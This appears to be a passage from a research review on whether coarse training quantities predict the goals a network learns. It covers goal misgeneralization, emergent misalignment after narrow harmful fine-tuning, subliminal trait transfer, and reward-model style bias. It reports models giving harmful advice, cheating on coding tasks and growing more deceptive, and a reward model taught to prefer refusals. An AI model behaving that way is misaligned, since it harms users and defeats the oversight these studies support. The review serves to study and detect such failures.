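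*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) applied the LLC to a similar case. An agent was trained to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left equally often. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese when it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. At each change in behaviour, regret (the difference between the best possible average reward and the agent's own) fell sharply and the estimated LLC rose sharply.

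In their extension of singular learning theory, regret replaces loss, so the posterior can favour a simple policy with more regret over a complex one with less. Wang and Murfet suggest that this may explain goal misgeneralization, since "go to the corner" is probably simpler than "go to the cheese". But the stages in this experiment also differed in regret, so researchers could tell them apart without the LLC. The rise in the LLC shows only that the agent's policy had become more complex. Elliott and colleagues could see that the policy was now aimed at cheese from maps of the direction the agent tended to move from each square.

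LLC estimates made partway through training also need some care. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the definition of the LLC assumes a local minimum, but training can stall at a point where the loss still decreases in some directions.

One remedy is to change the training objective. Suppose the coin is somewhere other than the end in one level out of 10,000. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.01% of its average reward, so training may never correct this behavior. But the agent fails completely in that one level, so a method that concentrates on the levels with the most regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) will keep returning to that level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst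 expected regret. In its gridworld experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels, although they did not always find the ideal policy. Such methods can help only if the designers' set of possible levels includes some where the two goals conflict.

### Predicting preferences from ten numbers

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) came much closer to a coarse description of what agents pursue. They trained each agent to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained many of the agents to reach a second object. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first.

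Nothing in training determined these choices, but they were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give every object a score for each agent. In 90% of the remaining pairs, the agent more often chose the object with the higher score. Shape usually mattered more than colour.

To predict an agent's choices from its training history, Brown and Young describe the agent, whose network has 4.8 million weights, by ten values, one for each colour and shape. In their model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training on an object raises those values until the sum reaches a target.

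A simplified version with invented numbers shows how history matters. Suppose the target is 4, all values start at zero, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a red ring, red already contributes 2, and the missing 2 is split between red and ring:

| Feature | After training on red cross | After further training on red ring |
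|---|---|---|
| red | 2 | 3 |
| cross | 2 | 2 |
| ring | 0 | 1 |

The agent now values a red cross at 5 and a red ring at 4, so it would tend to choose the cross, even though its latest training rewarded only the ring. Brown and Young did observe the effects behind this result. Old values persisted, while repeated features gained value and held back the learning of new ones.

The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It uses one set of 57 fitted constants for all 298 agents. Even when Brown and Young fitted the constants only to agents trained in one stage, the model predicted the preferences of two-stage agents well.

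These ten numbers are about as coarse as any quantity in this debate, and they describe what an agent tends to pursue. But Brown and Young chose the features, and they calculated the numbers from the training history and the behaviour of similar agents, not from measurements of the network. They also trained only one agent for each random setup, so it is hard to tell how much preferences would vary across repeats of the same training. And for a language model, nobody has a list of features comparable to colour and shape.

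### Flatness at equal loss

Loss also doesn't determine how useful a network will be for other tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to fill in missing words in artificial languages. They had designed the languages themselves, so they knew the lowest loss any network could reach. They then tested how well the networks' internal features worked for other tasks, such as identifying part of a sentence's grammatical structure.

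One experiment compared two networks with 235 million weights each. One was trained normally, and the other had an extra objective designed to make its features less useful without raising its loss. The experiment also measured the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction, so a lower value means a flatter solution.

| Training | Loss | Accuracy on the other task | Trace of the Hessian |
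|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.20 | 55.7% | 8.01 |
| With the extra objective | 3.20 | 50.2% | 19.34 |

Flatness tracked a difference between the networks that did not show up in their loss. The same was true among networks of different sizes with nearly equal loss. As size increased, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

Liu and colleagues explain why training should find flat solutions. Language is partly unpredictable, so individual examples keep pushing the weights around even after the average loss has reached its minimum. If many solutions have the same minimal loss, these pushes gradually move the weights towards the flatter ones.

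Liu and colleagues also proved a result about a simple language of brackets, in which every sentence has as many left brackets as right ones and the network must fill in a missing bracket. One solution uses two neurons to count the difference between left and right brackets. Another gives the same answers by combining many neurons with random weights. Many of these neurons are active at once and partly cancel one another, which makes the solution less flat. They show that the flattest solution can, with high probability, learn from a few examples to count the difference correctly in any string of brackets, including unbalanced ones. In this case flatness selects the rule that people would want, but we know this only because the theorists had worked out both solutions.

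Most of their experiments tested new tasks on text from the same distribution as the training data, and they left a systematic study of other distributions to future work. The tasks also measured ability rather than goals.

Later results make flatness look less dependable even as a guide to ability. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned models from two families on four companies' tasks. Among runs with the same model, dataset and method, lower loss generally went with better task performance, but at equal loss, flatness did not reliably help predict performance. They measured flatness by the trace of the Fisher information, which equals the trace of the Hessian when a model's predictions match the true probabilities. Liu and colleagues studied pre-training on artificial languages, so this finding does not refute theirs,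 but it is a reason not to expect their result to hold everywhere.

Two other studies found something in between. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a short phase of training that favoured flat solutions helped a billion-weight language model retain its earlier abilities after further training on three datasets, but not on a fourth. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that a model trained with higher weight decay did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning than a model that differed only in its weight decay, even though its pre-training loss was higher (2.71 versus 2.61).

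### From one training run to another

All these uses of coarse measurements assume that a reading means the same thing in different networks. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested a version of this assumption on small transformers learning addition modulo 97, where sums wrap around to 0 after 96. Truong took copies of the networks saved partway through training, tripled the weight decay for 200 steps, and measured the effect on test loss 500 steps after the increase began.

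Fifteen coarse descriptors of the weights, internal activity and gradients helped to predict the effect within a training run, even after Truong accounted for the loss and the overall size of the weights. Truong then used the descriptors to match copies from different runs that should respond alike. They seemed to improve the matches by 16.1%, but 30% of placebo versions did at least as well. Truong made the placebos by shuffling the part of the descriptors that the ordinary measurements could not predict.

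The test could have missed a weak signal, did not include the LLC among its descriptors, and did not involve a choice between rival rules. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that we can learn what a measurement means from a few labelled networks and then apply it to a new one. Wang and Murfet's LLC results avoid some of this difficulty because they compare the same network's LLC across datasets, but the networks they studied all had nearly the same design.

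### A rule nobody had planned

Li and colleagues designed their task around two rules, but some networks followed a third on the held-back strings, answering true whenever the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. They cannot have relied on this rule for ordinary strings, because it gets half the negative examples wrong. Li and colleagues suspect it was left over from an early stage of training, and the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar kinds of strings. This third rule appeared only in networks with one layer and no weight decay.

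Even the average accuracy on the held-back strings would not have revealed this rule. Of all strings of 20 parentheses with equal counts but incorrect nesting, 55% begin with a closing parenthesis. A network that used only the first symbol would therefore be about 55% accurate on them, and so would one that rejected a random 55%. Li and colleagues noticed the third group because they compared the networks' answers string by string.

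Wang and Murfet's parenthesis experiments included no networks of this type, since all of theirs had at least two layers and some weight decay. The LLC might have been unusual in networks of this type too, which would have been a reason to examine them, but it would not have revealed the role of the first symbol. In the parenthesis task, coarse geometry can distinguish two rules that the experimenters have already written down, but to find the third, someone had to examine the networks' answers on inputs where it made a difference.

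*Math for AI safety* lists predicting out-of-distribution behaviour as an open problem. According to the paper, researchers currently find out which of several possible generalizations a network has learned only by observing it after training. The paper proposes a small test case based on the coin game, in which a network learns to imitate perfect play and the coin's position is random in a small fraction of training episodes. A theory that predicted how the network's behaviour depends on this fraction would be an advance on classifying networks after training, but it would still start from a game whose designers know both possible goals.

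## Fine-tuning experiments: do loss and stability track broad misalignment?

Researchers don't have a short list of a language model's possible goals, but they can train a model towards bad behaviour and record coarse quantities, such as loss, as it changes. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity.

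Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Models fine-tuned on matched examples of secure code did not show it. The usual test is to ask a model eight open-ended questions many times and have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

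Broad misalignment is a good test case for macroscopic theories because researchers can plot a coarse training quantity, such as loss, directly against a measure of the model's values. That measure still describes a disposition, since it is a count of the model's answers and doesn't identify the model's goals.

### Loss on harmful data

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (June 2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned two of Alibaba's Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on narrow datasets such as insecure code, risky financial advice and bad medical advice. In most cases, the lower a model's loss on its training data, the worse its answers to unrelated questions. The relationship was roughly logarithmic.

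A learning schedule sets how the learning rate changes during training. A different schedule might lead to weights that fit the harmful data equally well but make the model behave better elsewhere. The abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a test of this possibility with 29 schedules, on one model and one dataset of risky financial advice. No run combined similar or lower loss with clearly better alignment.

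| Test questions | Correlation between loss and alignment score | Largest exception, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 versions of the original questions | 0.83 | 16.1 |
| 320 questions about harmful topics | 0.84 | 1.5 |
| 200 ordinary user questions | 0.51 | 4.1 |

The last column gives the biggest lead in alignment score that any run had over a run with higher loss. With hundreds of pairs, noise can easily make one such lead look large, and the leads shrank when Zhang and colleagues used more questions. The correlation is also much weaker for ordinary questions. Loss accounts for about 71% of the variation in alignment (the squared correlation) for the harmful topics but only 26% for the ordinary questions.

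This is a real correlation between a macroscopic observable and something close to values. But Zhang and colleagues did not search very hard for exceptions, and they acknowledge in their slides on the study that the schedules may not have led to meaningfully different solutions. If all the runs reached nearly the same solution, their similar behaviour is little evidence about whether other solutions exist.

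### Why loss tracked harm here

In these experiments, a low loss means the model assigns high probability to the harmful answers in its training data. If fine-tuning raises the probability of each harmful token from 0.05 to 0.6, the loss falls from 3.00 to 0.51, and the model has by definition become more likely to give harmful answers to questions like those in the data. Surprisingly, it also becomes more likely to give harmful answers to other questions.

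The same fall in loss on careful, correct answers would have meant that the model had become more likely to give such answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on correct and incorrect answers to the same kinds of question, in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. Only the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment. The fall in loss from 3.00 to 0.51 does not, by itself, show which kind of answer the model had learned.

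Loss on harmful answers is therefore like a perceptron student's overlap with a known teacher, because both get their meaning from a reference that somebody chose. An auditor could compute an unfamiliar model's loss on a collection of harmful answers, and a low loss would be good evidence that the model tends to answer that way, though the auditor could also just ask it the questions.

Even when the training data is known, the relationship between loss and misalignment varies between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on the same 13 datasets. Training converged for one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, but its share of misaligned answers rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%. They suspect their fine-tuning method couldn't adjust most of the parts of this model that pass information between tokens. They don't compare the models' losses, so we can't tell whether Qwen3.8-27B fitted the harmful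 answers as closely as the others did. Still, a curve relating loss to misalignment in one model can't safely be reused for another.

Changing the prompts that accompany the training answers can also reduce broad misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) left the harmful answers unchanged but put a one-line instruction before each example, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and removed it before testing. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, but their broad misalignment mostly disappeared. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. In the example above, an instruction that raised the initial probability of a harmful token from 0.05 to 0.4 would lower the loss to 0.92 before any training.

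A model can therefore learn harmful answers without becoming broadly harmful, a result that the search over learning schedules failed to achieve. The counterexample is imperfect because Tan and colleagues compare the models' narrow behaviour, not their losses. The misalignment also isn't entirely gone, since some other instructions at test time still bring it out.

It is also hard to know which data are harmful. Tan and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by training models on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some.

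In subliminal learning, first reported by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from training data that contain no visible sign of it. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a teacher is told to love wolves, for example, and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a student on the rest. In one of their experiments, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9% to 50%. The effect largely vanished when the student saw a different system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) in testing than in training. It disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small add-on. *Examining the Impact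 of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment can pass to a student even when the student writes all the training text itself and the teacher only scores its tokens. That study also used LoRA, so its result doesn't contradict the claim that the effect depends on it. But when such transfer happens, reading the training data along with the loss curve would not reveal what the student had learned.

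### Why training finds the general solution

A model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming malicious in general, but ordinary fine-tuning rarely produces this narrow solution. *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the general solution, in which the model becomes broadly malicious, using two coarse measurements. Efficiency is how far the loss falls per unit of weight norm (the length of the change in the weights), and stability is how well the solution survives random disturbances to the weights. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the general solution is, by these measures, much easier to reach than the narrow one.

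An example with invented numbers shows why efficiency should matter. Suppose the general and narrow solutions both lower the loss by 0.6, but the general one needs a weight change of length 3 and the narrow one a change of length 6. The general solution then lowers the loss by 0.2 per unit of length, and the narrow one by 0.1. If training also adds a penalty of 0.01 times the squared length, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.36, so the net reductions are 0.51 and 0.24. Training should then favor the general solution.

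Stability is close to what the LLC measures, since both depend on how the loss changes when the weights move away from a solution. So these experiments extend the comparison between the parenthesis rules to large language models, where the solutions being compared differ in values.

Wang and colleagues trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, and again got broad misalignment. Because a score for each answer contains much less information than a written example, they infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the original model already represents it. If so, a small change to the weights could be enough to bring it out.

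These measures predict how far a learned behaviour will spread, which is useful to know before fine-tuning a model on data of uncertain quality, but they don't show what the behaviour is. If the medical advice in the training data were good instead of bad, a general tendency to be careful might well be more efficient than carefulness about medicine alone, and produce the same measurements. To compare the general solution with a narrow one, researchers also had to build the narrow one, which meant deciding in advance which behaviour should stay unchanged.

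Askin and colleagues built an artificial language in which each prompt is a sequence of hidden steps and each task has two valid kinds of answer. In one task, for example, the answer can be either the last step or the first. They called one kind "aligned" and the other "misaligned", though neither is morally better. They trained a small network to give aligned answers everywhere, then fine-tuned it to give misaligned answers for a single task and topic. The misaligned answers spread to other tasks and topics, much as harmful behaviour does in real models.

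In both the artificial language and ordinary English, the behaviour spread more readily to prompts with the same task (such as giving advice) than to prompts on the same topic (such as medicine). In the artificial language, it also spread further from tasks that the network had originally learned more accurately. This is another case in which a macroscopic observable, here accuracy, predicts how far a behaviour spreads, though the evidence comes from only six tasks. Because the labels were arbitrary, an observer could not have worked out from the pattern of spreading which kind of answer was the bad one.

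### Is there a sharp transition?

A sudden change inside the network might be a useful warning even if it didn't identify the new behaviour. Turner and colleagues (2025) reported such a change. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes it as a phase transition in which the model learns a direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps.

The experiments used a very small form of LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix. The rank is the number of columns in B. For a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, full training adjusts 25 million weights, while a rank-1 add-on has only 10,000, few enough for researchers to follow the add-on's direction from step to step.

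In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues tried to reproduce the transition. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and reversed the order in a second series. To detect turns in the add-on's path, they drew arrows from its position at each step to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later, and took the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The cosine is −1 on a straight path, where the arrows point in opposite directions, 0 at a right-angled turn, and +1 at a complete reversal.

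The experiments reproduced emergent misalignment. In the first phase of training on risky advice, there was also a sudden turn at about step 200, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour and didn't recur in later phases. Instead, the cosine kept rising and falling whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

This is a reason not to rely on the transition as a warning, but it doesn't refute the original finding. Turner and colleagues studied a model's first exposure to harmful data, so the absence of a turn in later phases doesn't directly contradict their result. Rao and colleagues also used only one model for these tests, and they seem to compare the turn in their rank-1 runs with misalignment rates from runs with a larger add-on, which would weaken the comparison considerably.

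More troubling for the field, Rao and colleagues found that the realigned model's apparent resistance to further misalignment was largely an effect of answer length, a superficial property of the data. At first, the misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice, and it then stayed aligned through another round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the realigned model again.

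Other researchers do find transitions, but these don't necessarily coincide with changes in behaviour. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that behaviour shifts substantially later than the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the data push on the weights. An engineer could use such a peak as an early warning to inspect the model, but it wouldn't show what to look for, because learning something useful can also produce large gradients.

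### What one misalignment rate hides

This section has so far used the misalignment rate as the measure of values when judging loss and stability. That rate is a single number, and Domingues and colleagues tested how much it leaves out. Their benchmark has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous content. It excludes items from the same subject area as the fine-tuning data, to avoid counting the narrow behaviour itself.

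For each behaviour, they measure how much fine-tuning raised its rate from r to r′, as a share of the room it had to rise:

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A behaviour that goes from 50% to 75% has a shift of 0.5, the same as one that goes from 0% to 50%.

Fine-tuning eight models on 13 datasets produced 104 fine-tuned models. The usual misalignment rate was also calculated for each from the original eight questions. This rate is a reasonable guide to the overall size of the change, and its rank correlation with the average shift is 0.84. When two fine-tuned models had identical rates, their average shifts typically differed by only 0.04, compared with 0.24 for pairs with different rates.

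Models with identical rates often differed in their individual behaviours. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs with identical rates and looked in each pair for the behaviour on which the two models differed most. The median difference was 0.28, four times what they would expect from measurement noise. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

A misalignment rate of zero can be misleading. The models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, yet their shift in discrimination was 0.18. Fine-tuning on a set of bad mathematical answers also produced a rate of 0.00, but a shift of 0.31 in deception. The rate was a particularly poor guide to deception and sycophancy, accounting for only 28% and 43% of their variation. These behaviours are close to the ones that separate the honest assistant A from the approval-seeking assistant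 B, so a low misalignment rate would be weak evidence that a model was not like B.

These figures depend on language models as judges and on a single training run for each combination of model and dataset. Repeating the training might shrink or change some differences between profiles. They would probably not vanish, though, because Wang and colleagues had already seen such differences in GPT-4o. Their models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations.

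The behaviours can also appear at different times. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) tested a smaller Qwen model at every checkpoint as they fine-tuned it on flawed medical answers. Hallucination (making up facts) rose early in training, before malicious behaviour did. An average of the two would rise smoothly and not show which rose first.

A coarse number can still help detect emergent misalignment. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente asked four leading models to play various characters and fill in a questionnaire about moral values. They computed one number for how much the answers varied between characters and another for how consistent each character was. Fine-tuning on insecure code raised the variation by 55% on average and lowered the consistency by 65%, while secure code had much smaller effects. Both numbers are sensitive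 to emergent misalignment, but they only measure how well a model keeps its characters apart, so they can't identify which character it has become.

Separate scores for eight behaviours are better than a single score, but the objection still applies, because two models could match on all eight and differ on a ninth behaviour that nobody included.

### Directions for traits

Some coarse quantities inside a model do carry content. When a model reads or writes a token, the activity of its neurons at one layer forms a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a vector. To find a direction for misalignment, researchers can average this vector over many misaligned answers and subtract the average over many aligned ones:

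v = (average over misaligned answers) − (average over aligned answers)

The score of a new activity vector a is its component along v, or a·v / |v|, which reduces the activity of thousands of neurons to one number related to misalignment. Suppose there are only two neurons, and their average activities are (3, 1) for misaligned answers and (1, 1) for aligned ones. Then v is the difference, (2, 0), and an activity of (2.5, 4) scores 2.5.

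Wang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2025) used this method on a misaligned model. Adding the direction to the activity of an aligned model made that model misaligned, and removing it from several differently trained misaligned models made them more aligned. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which apply the same idea to named character traits. The researchers get the model to give some answers that display a trait and some that don't, and use a language model to check whether each answer displays it.

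The meaning of v comes from how we label the answers, not from the formula, as with the observables in susceptibilities and the overlaps in a Hopfield network. If we swapped the labels, v would become (−2, 0), and the same activity would score −2.5. If we sorted the answers by length instead, the same subtraction would give a direction for length. If the misaligned answers happened to be shorter, as in Rao and colleagues' first experiment, v could mix misalignment with length.

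Wang and colleagues used fewer labels. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity while it processed ordinary text, which gave them 2.1 million features without labelling any examples as misaligned. They introduced labels afterwards. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most in models they knew to be misaligned, then strengthened or weakened each one and graded the model's answers. Ten features had strong effects. The strongest was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature.

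The change in this one feature's activity, averaged over 44 questions, perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. This result is partly circular, because the feature was chosen using some of the same misaligned models. A harder test mixed bad examples into good data. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

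In another test, the researchers trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks. The resulting model had a misalignment score of zero, but the feature was more active in it than in a model that did not cheat, and it was also more deceptive on other tests. The feature therefore contained information about bad behaviour that they had not selected it to detect. It is also much more informative than loss, because a rise in the feature suggests what kind of problem to look for.

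Zhang and colleagues show that labels can be introduced even later. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they recorded a model's activity on each test question and measured it along 150 random directions that had no particular meaning. They then used alignment scores from fine-tuned models to fit a statistical model that combined these measurements. It predicted which questions would get the worst answers after fine-tuning, accounting for roughly 20% to 50% of the variation.

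Being able to do without such labels matters most for traits that nobody suspects. Wang and colleagues repeated the first step of their search using only the fine-tuning data, without the questions designed to bring out misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three features for sarcasm were still among the 100 that had changed most. An auditor who didn't suspect malice could have read the texts that activate each of these 100 features and noticed the unpleasant ones, but would still have had to recognize them as a problem.

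Wang and colleagues say they don't know how to identify which features cause bad behaviour without a test for that behaviour. Their fine-tuning was also short and its effects were blatant, so the important features were likely to be among those that changed most. After months of varied training, far more than 100 features might have changed, and a feature representing a wish to please users might not alarm someone reviewing them.

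## Intervention studies: reading preferences from how a model responds

Physicists often learn about a material by disturbing it. Outside a magnetic field, a piece of aluminium and a piece of copper both have zero magnetization. In a field, the aluminium acquires a weak magnetization along the field and the copper a weak one against it. The ratio of magnetization to field, called the magnetic susceptibility, is a single number for the whole piece of metal, and its sign distinguishes the aluminium from the copper.

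The honest assistant A and the approval-seeking assistant B also look the same in training. Researchers can change such a system's training data, or what it believes about whoever judges its answers, and infer its preferences from how its behaviour changes.

### Scaling up from a small language model

Baker and colleagues treat a neural network like a material in a magnetic field, with changes in the training data taking the place of the field. Using the resulting susceptibilities, they separated the induction circuit of a small language model from its other attention heads.

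After the head's average is subtracted, a negative value suggests that the head helps to predict a token, and a positive value suggests that it hinders the prediction. The induction circuit tended to help predict repeated sequences while the other heads hindered their prediction, and the roles were reversed for the ends of words. A weaker pattern, which accounted for less than 1% of the variation, partly matched the heads that earlier researchers had linked to closing brackets. The dominant pattern was nearly the same for every head, so an analyst who kept only that pattern would have lost most of what distinguishes the heads' functions.

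That model had 3 million weights. *Towards Spectroscopy* presents evidence that groups of tokens with similar susceptibilities in a 14-million-weight model persist in larger ones, but notes that nobody has demonstrated the analysis at frontier scale. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) applied the method outside language in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. They trained a transformer to generate grids in which a connected path of occupied squares runs from bottom to top. The susceptibilities suggested that sparser grids would be better for learning about paths, and networks retrained on more of them did learn faster.

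*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that by late 2026 researchers had applied LLC estimates and related susceptibility methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model with 9 billion. Ji, Wang and Sun checked this kind of measurement against a known mechanism in Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion weights. They altered and removed parts of the model to find out which of its 144 components help to match brackets, then compared the results with the LLC and with the curvature of the loss. They did not test susceptibilities, which rest on the same theory and usually on the same sampling methods.

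The agreement was limited. In the finished model, ranking components by their LLC estimates gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of removing them (rank correlation 0.64). For brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not mapped the circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16. During training, changes in a component's curvature correlated with changes in the effect of removing it (median correlation 0.51). But they correlated almost as strongly with changes in the effect of removing the median component (0.50), so most of the agreement came from a trend across the whole network.

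Ji and colleagues also found that, with standard settings, the usual sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, although it is meant to explore weights close to the trained ones. Measurements from such samples may not describe the trained network well. One way to test the susceptibilities despite this is to use them to choose new training data, retrain, and see whether the model changes as predicted.

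### A reward model that preferred long answers

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, ran this test on a reward model. Reward models learn from pairs of answers with a label for the better one. If the model gives the two answers scores of r₁ and r₂, its probability that answer 1 is better is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

If the better answer scores 2 higher, the reward model gives it a probability of 0.88, for a loss of 0.13. If it scores 2 lower, the loss is 2.13. Developers then train assistants to produce answers with high scores, so quirks in the reward model's scoring can affect how an assistant behaves.

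Reward models are known to favor longer answers. Wang and colleagues note that the longer answer is preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs in open datasets, and that reward models trained on such data develop a strong preference for length from this mild imbalance. They trained their own reward model, starting from Google's Gemma 2 9B, on 74,508 pairs. They tried to correct the length preference by patterning, which Wang and Murfet had previously demonstrated only on small networks, including one trained on the parenthesis task.

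They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark of 1,327 prompts. Each prompt has correct and incorrect answers, each in a short version, a long version, and a long version with formatting such as headings and lists. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal ones, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in Hard ones. The reward model chose correctly in 87.6% of Easy comparisons but only 42.4% of Hard ones, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

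The observables were the losses on the three kinds of comparison, averaged over the local posterior around the trained weights. Their susceptibilities to each training pair form a matrix χ with 3 rows and 74,508 columns. Wang and colleagues chose a target dμ of (2, −1, −2), which means raising the Easy loss and lowering the other two. A model that stops relying on style should do worse where style gives away the correct answer and better where style misleads. Each training pair then gets the weight

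weight = 1 + α × (the pair's entry in χ⁺dμ)

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ and α sets the strength of the intervention. Roughly, a pair gains weight if its susceptibilities resemble the target. Two groups of training pairs illustrate this, using their average susceptibilities for the benchmark's chat questions:

| Source of pairs | Easy | Normal | Hard | Match with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
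| OffsetBias | 0.026 | −0.015 | −0.074 | 0.21 |
| Magpie Ultra | −0.012 | −0.004 | −0.005 | −0.01 |

The match is 2 × Easy − Normal − 2 × Hard, which leaves out a correction for overlap between the observables. A positive susceptibility means that extra weight on the pair raises the loss. OffsetBias was designed to counter style bias, so it is reassuring that its pairs gained weight on average. Magpie Ultra pairs reasonable answers with visibly broken ones. Extra weight on its pairs lowers all three losses, but it lowers the Easy loss most, so these pairs lost weight on average, although someone choosing data by quality alone would probably have kept them.

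About 5% of pairs received negative weights, which ordinary training can't easily use. Wang and colleagues therefore swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs and used the absolute value of each weight. Changes this large are far outside the range where the formula is accurate. Wang and colleagues used the formula only to find the direction of the change, and chose the target and strength by trying several.

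They also tried a finer target, with 15 observables instead of three. These percentages are averages over five training runs:

| Accuracy | Original data | Three observables | Fifteen observables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming (Easy) | 96.3 | 52.2 | 94.6 |

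With three observables, the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank from 45 points to 17, while overall accuracy barely changed. The effect varied widely by subject. On chat questions, Easy and Hard accuracy both ended up near 66%, so the style bias almost disappeared. On programming questions, Hard accuracy rose only from 29.1% to 29.4%.

RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark that the observables don't use. It is a useful check but not fully independent, because Wang and colleagues consulted it when choosing the targets.

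The weights tend to be lower when the preferred answer is longer, but the correlation is only −0.23. When Wang and colleagues retrained the model with weights based on length alone, accuracy fell to 46.3% on Easy and rose to 72.0% on Hard, an overcorrection that amounts to a bias towards plain answers. They tried only one strength for this rule, so a better-tuned length penalty might have done well.

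Patterning also takes a lot of compute to fix this particular bias. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours. A rival method, SteerRM, suppresses formatting features inside a reward model without retraining it. Its best reported gain on Hard comparisons is 13.2 points, close to patterning's 14.2, although the two gains were measured on different reward models.

### Tracing a side effect

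The last row of the table covers questions like how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the correct response helps and the incorrect one refuses. On the Easy version of these comparisons, accuracy fell by 44 points, to little better than chance. Overall accuracy fell by only half a point, so anyone who looked only at that average would have missed the drop.

Because every weight belongs to a particular training pair, the cause could be traced to specific pairs. Refusals are usually short, so Wang and colleagues suspected pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a refusal. In 2,112 pairs, the preferred answer was not a refusal and was more than twice as long as the rejected refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. More than a quarter of them had negative weights, so the swap taught the model to prefer the refusal in those pairs.

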